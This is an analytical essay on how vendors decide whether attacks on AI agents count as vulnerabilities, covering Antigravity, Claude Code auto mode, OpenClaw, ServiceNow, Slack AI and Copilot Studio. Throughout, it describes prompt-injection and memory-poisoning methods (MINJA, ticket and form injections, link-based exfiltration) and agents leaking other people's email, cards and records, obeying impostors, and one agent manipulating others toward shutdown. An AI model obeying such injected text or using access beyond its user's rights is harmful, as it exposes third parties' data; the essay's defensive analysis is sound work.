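Google did not refuse Mindgard's report by widening its exclusions. It had reopened the report four days before the change, and Mindgard itself says that even the wider text did not cover its finding. Google may simply have been adding what it had learned from other researchers, as a list of known issues is meant to do. Still, a vendor that can widen its exclusions after a report arrives could in principle refuse anything. The change also makes it harder to tell later which thefts Google knew about when it refused a report,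 a problem that a dated history of changes would have solved with little effort.

The critics have a better argument in the list's origins. Google built Antigravity on code it had licensed from Windsurf, another AI code editor, and Rehberger had reported some of the same flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. Rehberger guesses that Google's security team wasn't prepared for the release. If so, the list recorded problems that Google had shipped and hadn't yet fixed, and the label "intended behavior" didn't reflect a deliberate decision.

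Vendors can reasonably reply that a boundary they never promised can't be breached, and that without this rule researchers could call almost any feature a flaw. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the software maintainer defnull complains about reports that assume an earlier break-in and then present normal behavior as the vulnerability. In one example, a web server shows visitors the files in a public folder, and the report assumes that someone has already put a link to a private system file there.

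Google used a similar argument against one Antigravity report and had a fair case. According to Lumia Security's *The Space Race*, Google dismissed the attack because its policy is to ignore attacks that work only from the victim's own computer. The attacker needed access to that computer to steal a token and give Antigravity orders as if they were the user. Someone with that access can already do a great deal of damage, much like the administrator in the Windows example. Lumia Security counters that security software would attribute the damage to Antigravity, which would help the attacker hide. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than access to the computer.

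Honest documentation also lets customers protect themselves. A company that reads "there's no enforcement" knows not to rely on the agent's caution. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley similarly defends Anthropic's ruling on the grounds that users who know auto mode is not a boundary can put one around it, using the operating system to isolate the agent and control its network access.

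This reply holds only if customers have a working control to add and know they need it. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes settings that let administrators require approval for every terminal command or confine commands to a sandbox. The default settings, however, appear to let commands run without approval and leave the sandbox off. When Google added a sandbox to Antigravity itself, the sandbox was also off by default and worked only on macOS, according to documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess. Most people never change a default, so a control that is off by default mainly protects customers who already understood the risk.

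### When the product promises more than the security page

The critics' case is strongest when a vendor presents a setting as a limit but its security staff do not treat it as one. Antigravity had a setting that controlled the agent's access to files listed in .gitignore. In the setting's description, Google advised caution about turning access on if those files contained credentials or other secrets. A developer who left it off could reasonably conclude that the agent could not read them. In PromptArmor's attack, the agent read them with an ordinary terminal command, and NDevTK found that the agent would empty the .gitignore list on request and then read the file that had been listed there. In its list of known issues, Google said that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that this caution was not enforced.

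Google made both statements, but only one appeared on the screen where developers chose their settings. The argument that nobody promised a boundary fails because Google promised one by offering the setting. The argument about honest documentation also fails, because a developer who has been told that the credentials file is off limits has no reason to move the credentials elsewhere.

Antigravity's trust prompt had a related problem. When a developer opened a project, Antigravity asked whether they trusted its authors. Mindgard found that if the developer answered no, the agent never finished loading. In the Microsoft editor that Antigravity builds on, people can decline and still do most of their work. A vendor can normally argue that someone who marks a project as trusted has accepted the risk, but the argument is much weaker if the product's main feature works only in trusted projects.

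Warnings fail in a similar way when the product encourages people to ignore them. Antigravity warned new users about data theft, but Google's recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval. Google also promoted a screen for running several agents at once and checking on them later. PromptArmor considers it "extremely implausible" that people using the product this way would review every action. Anthropic's study of approval prompts suggests that many would miss a dangerous command even if they reviewed every action.

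Marketing doesn't always create a trust boundary. Google writes in its Antigravity tutorial that artifacts, the plans and screenshots an agent produces as it works, "solve the trust gap". That claim is about whether the agent has done its job. Google doesn't name anything there that the agent cannot reach, so a researcher couldn't point to a specific limit that an attack had broken.

Anthropic's promotion of auto mode falls between these cases. In its August 7, 2026 announcement, Anthropic claimed that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure the company tested. In one outside evaluation, all 720 indirect prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode failed. A week after the announcement, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Someone who read only the headline results could easily have taken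 auto mode for a security boundary.

But these were claims about how auto mode compares with people clicking through prompts, and they can be true even if a determined attacker gets through. Anthropic's published figures also rule out a guarantee, since the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with testers and 7% of the artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Its later ruling was consistent with all of this.

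The "hard denies" feature in the announcement is more likely to mislead. Anthropic described these as actions the classifier is "designed to never approve", and they include sending code or secrets to an outside address. But the classifier can only refuse an action it recognizes as a hard deny, so a disguised theft might still get through. Claude Code also has similarly named deny rules, which let users block particular tools. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, these rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, so they are the better choice for a user who needs an enforced control.

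## What happens when several people share one assistant?

The vendors' rules work best when each session belongs to one person. A reviewer has to know whose session it was before excluding an injection that affects only the attacker, or content from a researcher's own session. In a *shared deployment*, several people use one assistant, one memory or one set of credentials, so a session may not clearly belong to any one of them. If five colleagues type into the same chat channel, all five can see a jailbreak by one of them. The assistant may also have access that the company meant for only one of them.

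The chat log still records who wrote an instruction and who submitted it. It is harder to tell whose authority the assistant used, and whether the instruction's writer had any right to use that authority.

### Anyone in the chat can give orders

Everyone who can talk to an assistant in a group chat can try to use its tools. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents treat people who don't own them. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat apps, files, a lasting memory and other tools. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, had an email account and talked to people on Discord, a group chat service. Each had an owner who controlled its settings. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

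The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless the request looked plainly harmful. They listed and moved files, ran commands and disclosed email. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of all the emails since the day before. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher. It later sent the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to extract a Social Security number from its owner's email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number and the owner's bank account details included.

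The agents also had no reliable way to recognize their owners. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and settings files, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

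One participant could even make an agent unavailable to everyone else. The agent Ash had published a researcher's name without consent, and the researcher rejected every remedy Ash offered until it agreed to leave the server. Ash then stopped answering people who had no part in the dispute, until Chris reversed this with a single message.

Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom an agent serves, who else it deals with and what it owes each of them. OpenClaw's system prompt names the owner, but the model can't verify that a message comes from them. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively".

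The study looked for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail. Its agents also had more power than a careful company would give them, including unrestricted command-line access. Some attempts didn't work. Jarvis refused to alter a stored email, and an agent called Doug refused a request to move a file, although its companion Mira had carried out the same request. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering.

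Ash's disclosure of the 124 records clearly meets the victim condition, since it gave other people's correspondence to someone with no right to it. The boundary condition is harder to apply. The researchers could message Ash because they shared a server with it, and no software restricted the mailbox to Chris, so access depended only on Ash's judgment about whom to obey.

### One person's question changes another person's answer

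An outsider who wants to plant a memory in someone's account has to get that person's assistant to read hostile text. If all users share one memory, an ordinary user can do the same damage just by asking questions.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this attack called MINJA. It exploits agents that store past questions with the reasoning used to answer them, and that retrieve the most similar ones as examples for each new question. Suppose an attacker wants anybody who asks about patient A to get patient B's prescription. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now saved under B. The agent uses that claim in its reasoning, looks up B and stores the exchange.

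The attacker then repeats the process, shortening the note each time. The agent keeps making the substitution because its own earlier answers now serve as examples. After four or five rounds the note is gone, and the memory contains a normal-looking question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves that record and copies the mistake.

Dong and colleagues tried MINJA on three agents, which handled medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. The agents ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both now old models. For each combination of agent, model and dataset, they chose nine pairs of things to swap, such as two patients or two products, and mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a bad record. The agents then produced the attacker's reasoning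 on 76.8% of the later questions that the attack targeted. Performance on unrelated medical and shopping questions fell by less than two percentage points on average, so an operator might not notice anything wrong.

Success rates varied widely. The attack worked 98.9% of the time on the GPT-4o shopping agent but 57.0% of the time when it swapped patients. In a further test with three of the patient pairs, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the researchers raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100. The attacks on medications and shopping barely weakened in the same test, so a large number of harmless records is a poor defense on its own. It might still protect a hospital's assistant, whose memory would contain far more than 100 ordinary records.

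Filtering did not work well either. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any question that might be risky. It caught 123 of the 135 attack questions in the patient dataset but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. A more specific instruction did better on the medical agent but caught no attacks on the other two. Giving each user a separate memory removes the basis of the attack, although someone who hijacks an account could still poison that user's memory.

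MINJA meets the victim condition because the shared memory carries its effects into other people's sessions, and this is enough to distinguish it from a self-jailbreak. The two are easy to confuse because the attacker writes and submits every instruction and gets back only a wrong answer that they had asked for. The boundary condition contributes little, because all users of a shared memory are allowed to add to it.

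In *Agents of Chaos*, a planted memory changed how an agent treated other people. A researcher persuaded the agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document online. The researcher added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. The researcher later added "holidays" with their own rules, and on one of them Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked, which could have spread the researcher's influence to them.

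### A junior employee's text, a senior employee's rights

Workplace assistants often act with the access rights of whoever is asking. This stops a junior employee from using the assistant to open a senior colleague's files, but the employee can still write something that the colleague's assistant will later read.

AppOmni, a security firm, demonstrated this in 2025 on Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow's software for managing support tickets and other office work. Aaron Costello, then the firm's chief of security research, set up a user who could create tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he submitted a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of another, restricted ticket into this one. He added that an agent that couldn't do this could look for others that could.

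An administrator then triggered an agent that sorts tickets. The agent read the instruction and recruited a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the junior user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role.

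ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behavior was intended, and it changed its documentation. According to The Hacker News (2025), the new text describes the risks of these configurations more clearly. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but no one seems to dispute what the agents did.

ServiceNow's answer is hard to reconcile with the test. The junior user had no right to read the restricted ticket but did, so the attack meets the boundary condition, and whoever wrote that ticket is a victim. The best defense of ServiceNow is that its access checks worked as designed. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that the software checks each step against the identity the agent is running as. In this attack, the agent ran as the administrator, who could read both tickets. This is the confused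 deputy problem, because the software checked the rights of the person whose request started the agent, not those of the person whose text directed it.

The attack works only if the agents' tools run without human approval, so ServiceNow could also reply that customers choose these settings. But by default, agents that a company deploys in the same place join the same team and can find and recruit one another. Costello writes that users often don't realize this.

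In 2025 ServiceNow did patch a different flaw in the same product, which affected Now Assist AI Agents and a related programming interface, CyberScoop reported. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* explains that an attacker could impersonate an administrator and have a built-in agent create a new administrator account, without ever logging in as a real user. Both attacks could give an attacker control, but the patched one relied on the software misidentifying who made the request. In the other attack, the software identified the user correctly but acted on text written by someone else, and ServiceNow left customers to deal with that problem.

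Slack had given a similar first answer the year before. Slack AI answers questions using messages from a company's chat workspace, including the asker's private channels and all public ones. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how one member could use this to steal another's secrets. The victim keeps an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. The attacker creates a public channel, which nobody else joins, and posts an instruction there. When the victim asks for the key, Slack AI retrieves both messages and follows the attacker's instruction. It shows the victim an error message with a link to "reauthenticate". The key is hidden in the link's address, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker. In PromptArmor's demonstration, Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, which would make the attack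 hard to trace.

PromptArmor reported this on August 14, 2024. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that the information in PromptArmor's first video was in a public channel, where every member can read it, and called this "intended behavior". Slack may have thought that nothing private had leaked. If so, it misunderstood the report, which was about a public message controlling what Slack AI did with a private one.

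PromptArmor published its findings the next day, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In its statement of August 21, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could, in limited circumstances, "phish users for certain data." It also said that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. The patch suggests that Slack recognized a flaw once it understood the attack, though publicity may have sped up its response.

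Both attackers had legitimate accounts at the same company as their victims. That narrows the set of possible attackers, which is a good reason for a lower severity rating. The attacks still had victims, though, because companies restrict tickets and private channels largely to keep colleagues out.

### One account for everybody

Some shared assistants don't use anybody's personal access rights. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* describes Anthropic's agent for Slack, which people summon by tagging it in a message. Claude Tag reaches other services with credentials that an administrator sets up for a whole workspace or one private channel, rather than those of the person who tags it. Tenable compares this to the accounts that companies have long given to automated tools, such as bots that publish new versions of software.

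With a shared account, nobody has to lend the group their own mailbox, and the assistant keeps working when an employee leaves. But the assistant may then have powers that the people giving it orders lack, as Hardy's compiler did. If an administrator sets up credentials for a private channel, the channel's member list in effect becomes the access list for everything those credentials can open.

ServiceNow customers can choose between the two arrangements. According to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user" with the permissions of the person who invoked it, but a company can instead create an "AI user" for it. For agents that run as dynamic users, ServiceNow also offers role masking, which limits the agent to roles that the person has and that an administrator has approved for that agent.

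Role masking could have prevented Costello's most serious result, because an agent that sorts tickets doesn't need the power to appoint administrators. It might not have protected the restricted ticket, since the agent has to read tickets to sort them. ServiceNow doesn't offer role masking for AI users, so a company that chooses a shared account has to restrict the account itself.

### A contractor asks for payroll

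Suppose four colleagues share an assistant in a chat channel, and only one of them, the payroll manager, has access to the payroll folder. The company adds a contractor to the channel, and the contractor asks the assistant to list everyone's salary. Whether the contractor gets the list depends on whose access rights the assistant uses.

If a shared assistant uses the access rights of the person asking, a contractor can't use it to open a restricted folder. The file permissions block the attempt however the contractor words the prompt.

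The outcome is worse if the assistant uses the owner's rights. Suppose the payroll manager set up the assistant with their own account, and the vendor describes the product as a personal assistant that works for its owner. The assistant can open the folder, so only the model's judgment about whether to help protects the salaries. If it answers, it has used the manager's access for someone who was never meant to have it, much as Ash did with the 124 email records.

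In the last design, the company gives the assistant one account that can open whatever any of the four colleagues can open. The vendor warns in its documentation that everyone in the channel can use everything the assistant can reach. The contractor gets the same list of salaries, but the vendor can reply that the product worked as documented. On this view, the company made the mistake by giving the account access to payroll or by letting the contractor into the channel.

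| Whose rights the assistant uses | What the contractor gets | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The asker's | Nothing | No flaw, because the access check worked |
| The owner's | Everyone's salary | A flaw, because the contractor used access that belonged to the owner |
| Everyone's combined | Everyone's salary | Documented behavior, because the company opened the account to the whole channel |

The colleagues lose the same amount of privacy in the second and third designs, so the victim condition can't explain why the rulings differ. When a stranger's email hijacks a worker's assistant, a reviewer can recognize an attack from the harm alone, because the stranger obviously had no right to give the assistant orders. The contractor did have that right, so whether the contractor attacked anyone depends on what those orders were allowed to achieve. In a shared deployment, then, a reviewer can't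 apply the victim condition on its own and must rely almost entirely on the boundaries that the vendor and the company have written down.

A vendor could turn the second design into the third without changing any code, by stating in its documentation that everyone in a channel shares the owner's access. Companies that read this could keep payroll out of the assistant's reach, but those that missed it would still have the same leak and could no longer report it as a vulnerability.

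Using the asker's rights leaves two gaps. First, the contractor could post a message with hidden instructions and wait for the payroll manager to ask about salaries, as in the attacks on Slack AI and ServiceNow. The assistant would then read the contractor's text with the manager's rights. Second, even without an attacker, if the payroll manager asks a proper question in the channel, the assistant may correctly open the folder but then post the answer where the contractor can see it. Ash made this kind of mistake when it said it would reply "silently via email only" and then posted its reply in a public Discord channel.

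A stricter assistant would open only what every member of the channel is allowed to open. It could not leak the payroll folder to the contractor by either route, but it also could not help the payroll manager with payroll questions in that channel. Companies that want one assistant for the whole team are unlikely to want this restriction.

### How the large vendors' rules apply

Microsoft assumes in its severity table for AI systems that the attacker and the victim are separate users, and it doesn't mention shared sessions. The owner's-rights design fits the table well enough, because the payroll manager is plainly another user. With a common account, a reviewer would have to decide whether an account that belongs to no individual counts as a user, and whether the data in a salary list belongs to the employees it names or to the company that keeps it.

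The bounty Microsoft ran for its workplace Copilot in early 2026 covered Copilot in Teams, the company's chat and meeting software, but the terms don't mention group chats. Two exclusions in the terms matter for shared assistants. Microsoft normally paid nothing for flaws in an agent that a user had designed insecurely, which could describe a company's homemade channel assistant with a combined account. It also excluded flaws that it would address by updating only the documentation. If Costello had found the ServiceNow problem in Copilot and Microsoft had answered as ServiceNow did, he would probably have earned nothing. Both exclusions concern payment, so Microsoft could still accept such a finding as a vulnerability.

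Google has a category for data taken from resources that an attacker shouldn't be able to reach. The payroll manager's folder fits this category, whether or not the contractor and the manager share a channel. The category is less useful for a combined account, because the company using the assistant has arguably decided that the contractor should have access to it.

The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's two programs. A contractor who regularly uses the agent is not obviously a third party, so the report may not count as third-party prompt injection under the safety program. The security program seems a better fit, but the contractor would still have to show what permissions the company had authorized.

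### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, the program that connects agents to chat apps and tools, according to its *Security trust model*. A gateway may serve a single person or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority". People who might attack one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating system accounts.

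A session identifier on a gateway determines where a message goes, but it doesn't control who can read it. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' conversations. Companies can restrict this access and give teammates different roles, but the maintainers describe the roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation".

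The maintainers also tell researchers which reports they usually close. An older version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* asks researchers to state explicitly that their report doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway, and it calls one operator being able to see another's data "expected". The current list of findings that the maintainers usually close without action includes claims that assume hostile users on one gateway, complaints about missing per-user authorization, and prompt injection that bypasses no policy, login or sandbox.

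The contractor's report about payroll would presumably be rejected under these rules, because the contractor had permission to message the agent and used only the tools the agent already had. So would a report about the 124 email records. The researcher who impersonated Chris would have a slightly better argument, because the researcher deceived the agent about who was speaking. But the researcher could already message Ash, and the false name fooled the model, with no sign that a software check had failed.

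The maintainers did accept a finding that looks much less harmful. GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) records a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to Slack. A company could restrict which workspace members could use the agent, but OpenClaw sometimes processed button clicks and form submissions before fully checking the sender. An unauthorized member could therefore insert text into an active session. The flaw alone did not give control of the host computer. It has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, and version 2026.2.25 fixed it.

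The outsider in that case gained only a small part of the access that every permitted sender already had. OpenClaw's maintainers still treated it as a vulnerability because a documented check had failed. A permitted sender can empty the mailbox without bypassing any check.

This makes the test much easier to apply. A reviewer has to check whether the sender was allowed to message the agent and whether a documented control failed, and can usually do both from settings and code. The reviewer doesn't have to guess what the sender intended or whether the model should have understood that a mailbox belonged to Chris.

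Whoever deploys a shared agent has to decide who trusts whom, and bears the loss if that decision is wrong. In an earlier version of their guidance, OpenClaw's maintainers call it a "real risk" to let everyone in a Slack workspace message an agent. They accept a company agent if all of its users belong to the same trust boundary and the agent handles only business. They say such an agent should have its own machine and accounts, with nobody's personal Google or Apple account signed in. They also warn that separate memories for each user help privacy but leave everyone in control of the same tools, so one user's session can still open the same files as another's.

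There is a good case for this arrangement, since OpenClaw is free software with no budget for bounties and its maintainers can't know whom a company will invite into a channel. Given what happened to Ash, they also can't honestly promise that a model will tell an owner from an impostor. They do offer controls that don't depend on the model. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown person's direct message with a pairing code instead of acting on it, and agents respond only in groups that the deployer has approved. These defaults protect people who never read the documentation, except on a few workplace chat services, where OpenClaw trusts every member of the workspace.

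This approach is weak because trust among colleagues depends on the subject. The four colleagues may trust one another with source code but not with salaries, so they form one trust boundary for some purposes and several for others. Under OpenClaw's model, the payroll manager would run a separate gateway for payroll, which is safe but loses the convenience of one shared assistant. The boundary can also change without anyone reconfiguring the gateway. If the deployer has approved the whole channel, adding the contractor in the chat app may let the contractor use the agent's authority without anyone having considered it.

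OpenClaw's rule on prompt injection also applies when only one person uses the assistant. Suppose a stranger's email makes the agent forward the owner's mail with tools it is allowed to use. There is an obvious victim, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all accept attacks of this type. But the email has bypassed no policy, login or sandbox, so under the published rules OpenClaw's maintainers would close the report. They have made the test decidable partly by keeping the boundary condition and dropping the victim condition. The owner can at least read the rules and keep the agent away from the mailbox, a choice that the people who wrote the emails in it don't have.

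## Who is the victim when a business offers an assistant to the public?

An assistant on a company's website involves three parties. A vendor supplies the model or the platform for building assistants. The operator, such as a travel company, writes the assistant's instructions and connects it to the company's systems. A member of the public then prompts it, often without an account at either company. Unlike colleagues who share an agent at work, this person is a stranger to the operator.

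A customer who types an override into such an assistant looks to the vendor much like someone jailbreaking a chatbot in their own session, because the customer wrote the instruction and got the answer. But any loss falls on people who took no part in the conversation. The assistant works with authority from the operator, which usually extends well beyond what the customer may do, so the customer is in the same position as the Tymshare customer who overwrote the billing file.

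Sometimes only the operator loses anything. Brejlová reports in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* that people can use a simple customer chatbot as a free substitute for a paid AI service. The operator presumably pays for their questions. The losses can be much larger when an assistant can open and change records.

### Other people's cards and a free trip

In December 2025, Tenable published a test of an AI travel agent it had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which requires no coding. According to *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the agent could create, look up and change bookings, and quote prices for extras. Tenable filled the agent's records with invented customers and card numbers. SecurityBrief UK reports that Tenable instructed the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

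The agent at first refused to list the actions it could perform. It listed them all when the researchers phrased the request as if it were part of the agent's own instructions. They then asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details for all three.

Tenable had tried to prevent this by giving the agent an action that fetches one record instead of one that fetches several, but the agent ran the action once for each reservation. Even if the agent had been limited to one record per request, a customer could have asked for other people's bookings one at a time. The agent needed a check, enforced by ordinary software, that a booking belonged to the person asking for it.

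The researchers also got a free trip by injecting another instruction that made the agent change the price from $1,000 to $0. The agent was allowed to edit bookings so that customers could change details such as their travel dates, but this permission also covered the price.

The card theft clearly meets the victim condition, since other customers lost private data. The free trip harmed only the travel company. It still meets the boundary condition, because customers have no right to set their own prices. But the travel company had set that limit, and Microsoft had never promised to enforce it. From Microsoft's perspective, the agent used a permission its operator had given it. Reviewers at the two companies could therefore both apply the test correctly and disagree about whether the free trip was a vulnerability in their product.

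Tenable's own account doesn't support the claim in Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* that the finding was a critical vulnerability in Microsoft's platform. The account mentions no report to Microsoft, and its recommendations are all for businesses that use agents, such as limiting which fields an agent can edit. The test is good evidence of what can happen when an agent has these permissions, but Tenable chose them itself, so the result can't be used to estimate how many real travel companies grant them.

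### Customer records sent to an outsider

Microsoft did accept a report about another agent that researchers had built on Copilot Studio, and in 2025 it rated the zero-click theft in that report Critical. The security firm Zenity had copied a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey, which Microsoft presented on YouTube as an example for other businesses. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that Zenity connected its copy to a test version of Salesforce, which companies use to store customer records.

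The agent started work whenever an email arrived in its inbox. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the researchers, posing as an outsider, got the agent to reveal the names of its files and tools. They then emailed to ask for the contents of one file, and the agent replied with all of it. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimated that an agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. When another email told the agent to use its Salesforce tool, the agent sent back dozens of complete customer records.

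Zenity calls this indirect prompt injection. The label is debatable, because the outsider both wrote and submitted the instruction, and no employee was using the agent at the time, so the attack resembles a self-jailbreak carried out by email. But the reply contained records about other people, which the agent retrieved using access that only the company had.

Zenity reported the flaw on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 13, issued a fix on April 24 and paid Zenity $8,000 four days later. Microsoft classified the impact as information disclosure. It therefore doesn't reject a report merely because the researcher built the agent. But the stolen records were about the operator's customers, so it's unclear from this case whether Microsoft would have accepted a report of a loss to the operator alone.

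### Is the operator a "user other than the attacker"?

Copilot Studio falls under Microsoft's bounty program for its business applications, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. The program pays up to $30,000 for a Critical prompt injection, compared with $8,000 in the program for consumer Copilot. Like the consumer program, it normally pays nothing for an injection without a security impact on "users other than the attacker". A researcher who reported the free trip would have to persuade Microsoft that the travel company was such a user.

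The other exclusions support the researcher. They mention "user-created apps" and the misconfiguration of a service "by a user or administrator", so a user can be someone who builds or sets up a service. The employee who built the travel agent fits that description and isn't the attacker. Microsoft also says the program is meant to find flaws that affect "the security of our customers". Here the customer is the travel company, and the person prompting its agent may have no relationship with Microsoft.

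Microsoft's severity table is less favorable. It rates an injection Critical or Important only if it exposes "another user's data" or performs privileged actions on another user's behalf, and the business program pays only for those two ratings. Setting a price to $0 exposes no data. If the agent edits bookings through an employee's account, a researcher could argue that it acted on that employee's behalf, though this would be harder if the agent had its own account.

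I think the operator probably does count as a user, but the researcher may still not get a bounty. The argument depends on treating the employee as a user who created an app, and Microsoft normally pays nothing for vulnerabilities "based on" user-created apps.

The exclusion of user-created apps could also apply to the theft of card details, even though other customers are obvious victims. Microsoft could still fix a flaw in its platform without paying for the report. But if the fault lies entirely in how the travel company built its agent, Microsoft may have nothing to fix.

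Zenity's report seems to have avoided this problem by describing the platform. Its timeline lists the subject as "Copilot Studio agents vulnerable to prompt injection via triggers", which would cover other businesses' agents as well as Zenity's copy. Microsoft revised the program's terms several times in 2025, so the current exclusions may also differ from those that applied when it paid Zenity.

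Microsoft's general rules for online services protect organizations as well as individuals. Microsoft calls a tenant, roughly one organization's separate area of a service, the "uppermost logical security boundary". It considers a flaw cross-tenant if an attacker in one tenant can reach any other tenant's data. The business program pays $20,000 for cross-tenant disclosure. Tenable's prompts wouldn't qualify, because they worked only on a company that had given its own agent too much access.

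### The operator's mistake or the platform's?

A practical way to divide responsibility is to ask whether the attack would still work if the operator had set up the agent properly. In the travel company's case, it mostly would not. The company relied on instructions when it needed enforced controls, such as requiring customers to log in, limiting the agent to the logged-in customer's bookings, and having ordinary software calculate the price. With those controls, the same prompts might still have led the model to attempt the same actions, but the attempts would have failed.

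If the company had set a permission and the agent had bypassed it, as with the payroll folder, Microsoft would have been at fault. The business program adds 20% to an award when someone uses another Power Platform service to get a record they don't have access to in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database.

Some flaws are plainly the platform's responsibility. In an attack called ForcedLeak, an outsider could put instructions into a form that Salesforce customers use to collect sales inquiries. When an employee asked the company's agent about the inquiry, the agent added an image whose web address contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce allowed images only from approved sites, but Willison explains that one approved domain had expired, so researchers registered it and received the data. Operators could hardly have known that Salesforce's own list was out of date. Salesforce corrected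 the list and further restricted the addresses its agents could produce.

Zenity's attack is harder to assign. Zenity calls its own copy "misconfigured", because anonymous outsiders could start an agent with privileged access. Yet its researcher Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story*, says that agents aren't safe by design "even if you build them just right". Both claims suit Zenity, which sells protection for agents, but they are compatible. An operator can greatly reduce what an attacker can steal by accepting email only from known addresses and restricting the agent's access to records, but it can't make the model reliably ignore instructions in the text that still gets through.

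Two vendors responded to this problem differently in 2026. The security firm Capsule found that an outsider could put instructions into a form read by a Copilot Studio agent and make the agent email customer data to the outsider. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the data was still sent after Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behavior. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own side, so operators had nothing to do. Microsoft's official record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and names Copilot Studio as the affected product.

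Capsule found a similar attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the theft of data by email "configuration-specific", because operators could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that constant approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) records that both Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches, so Salesforce evidently found something to change in its own product too.

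Salesforce had a point, since operators choose what their agents may do without approval. But an optional control is a weak excuse for a default that lets a stranger's form entry direct an agent with access to customer records. Many small operators won't have the expertise to notice the problem, and they may also inherit flaws from add-ons they install on their websites. *Wild Chatbots* (Landerer, Martinez and colleagues) found serious vulnerabilities in 8 of the 20 chatbot plugins it studied, which more than 1,500 websites used.

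### A rule for the operator's own policy

Operators need their own version of the test, because a vendor can reasonably reject a report that matters a great deal to the business using its platform. An operator could put the rule in its disclosure policy like this:

> We treat a finding about our assistant as a security vulnerability if it lets someone take money or data from us or our customers, deceive our customers through the assistant, or see or change anything without our permission.

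The wording names the operator as a possible victim, so nobody has to argue about whether a company is a "user". It also lists specific losses, so embarrassment alone doesn't count. Embarrassment raises the same difficulty when a vendor counts itself as a victim.

Here is how the rule would apply to some of these cases, compared with Microsoft's likely answer if the assistant ran on Copilot Studio:

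| What happened | Who loses | Microsoft's likely answer | Operator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer sees other people's card details | Other customers | There is a victim, but probably no bounty if the operator's design is at fault | Vulnerability |
| A customer changes their own price to $0 | The operator | Probably no bounty | Vulnerability |
| An outsider's email extracts customer records | The operator and its customers | Accepted in Zenity's case | Vulnerability |
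| A customer gets the assistant to write insults | Nobody | Content issue | Product feedback |
| A customer uses the assistant for unrelated work | The operator, slightly | Probably no bounty | Vulnerability only if the customer gets past a usage limit |

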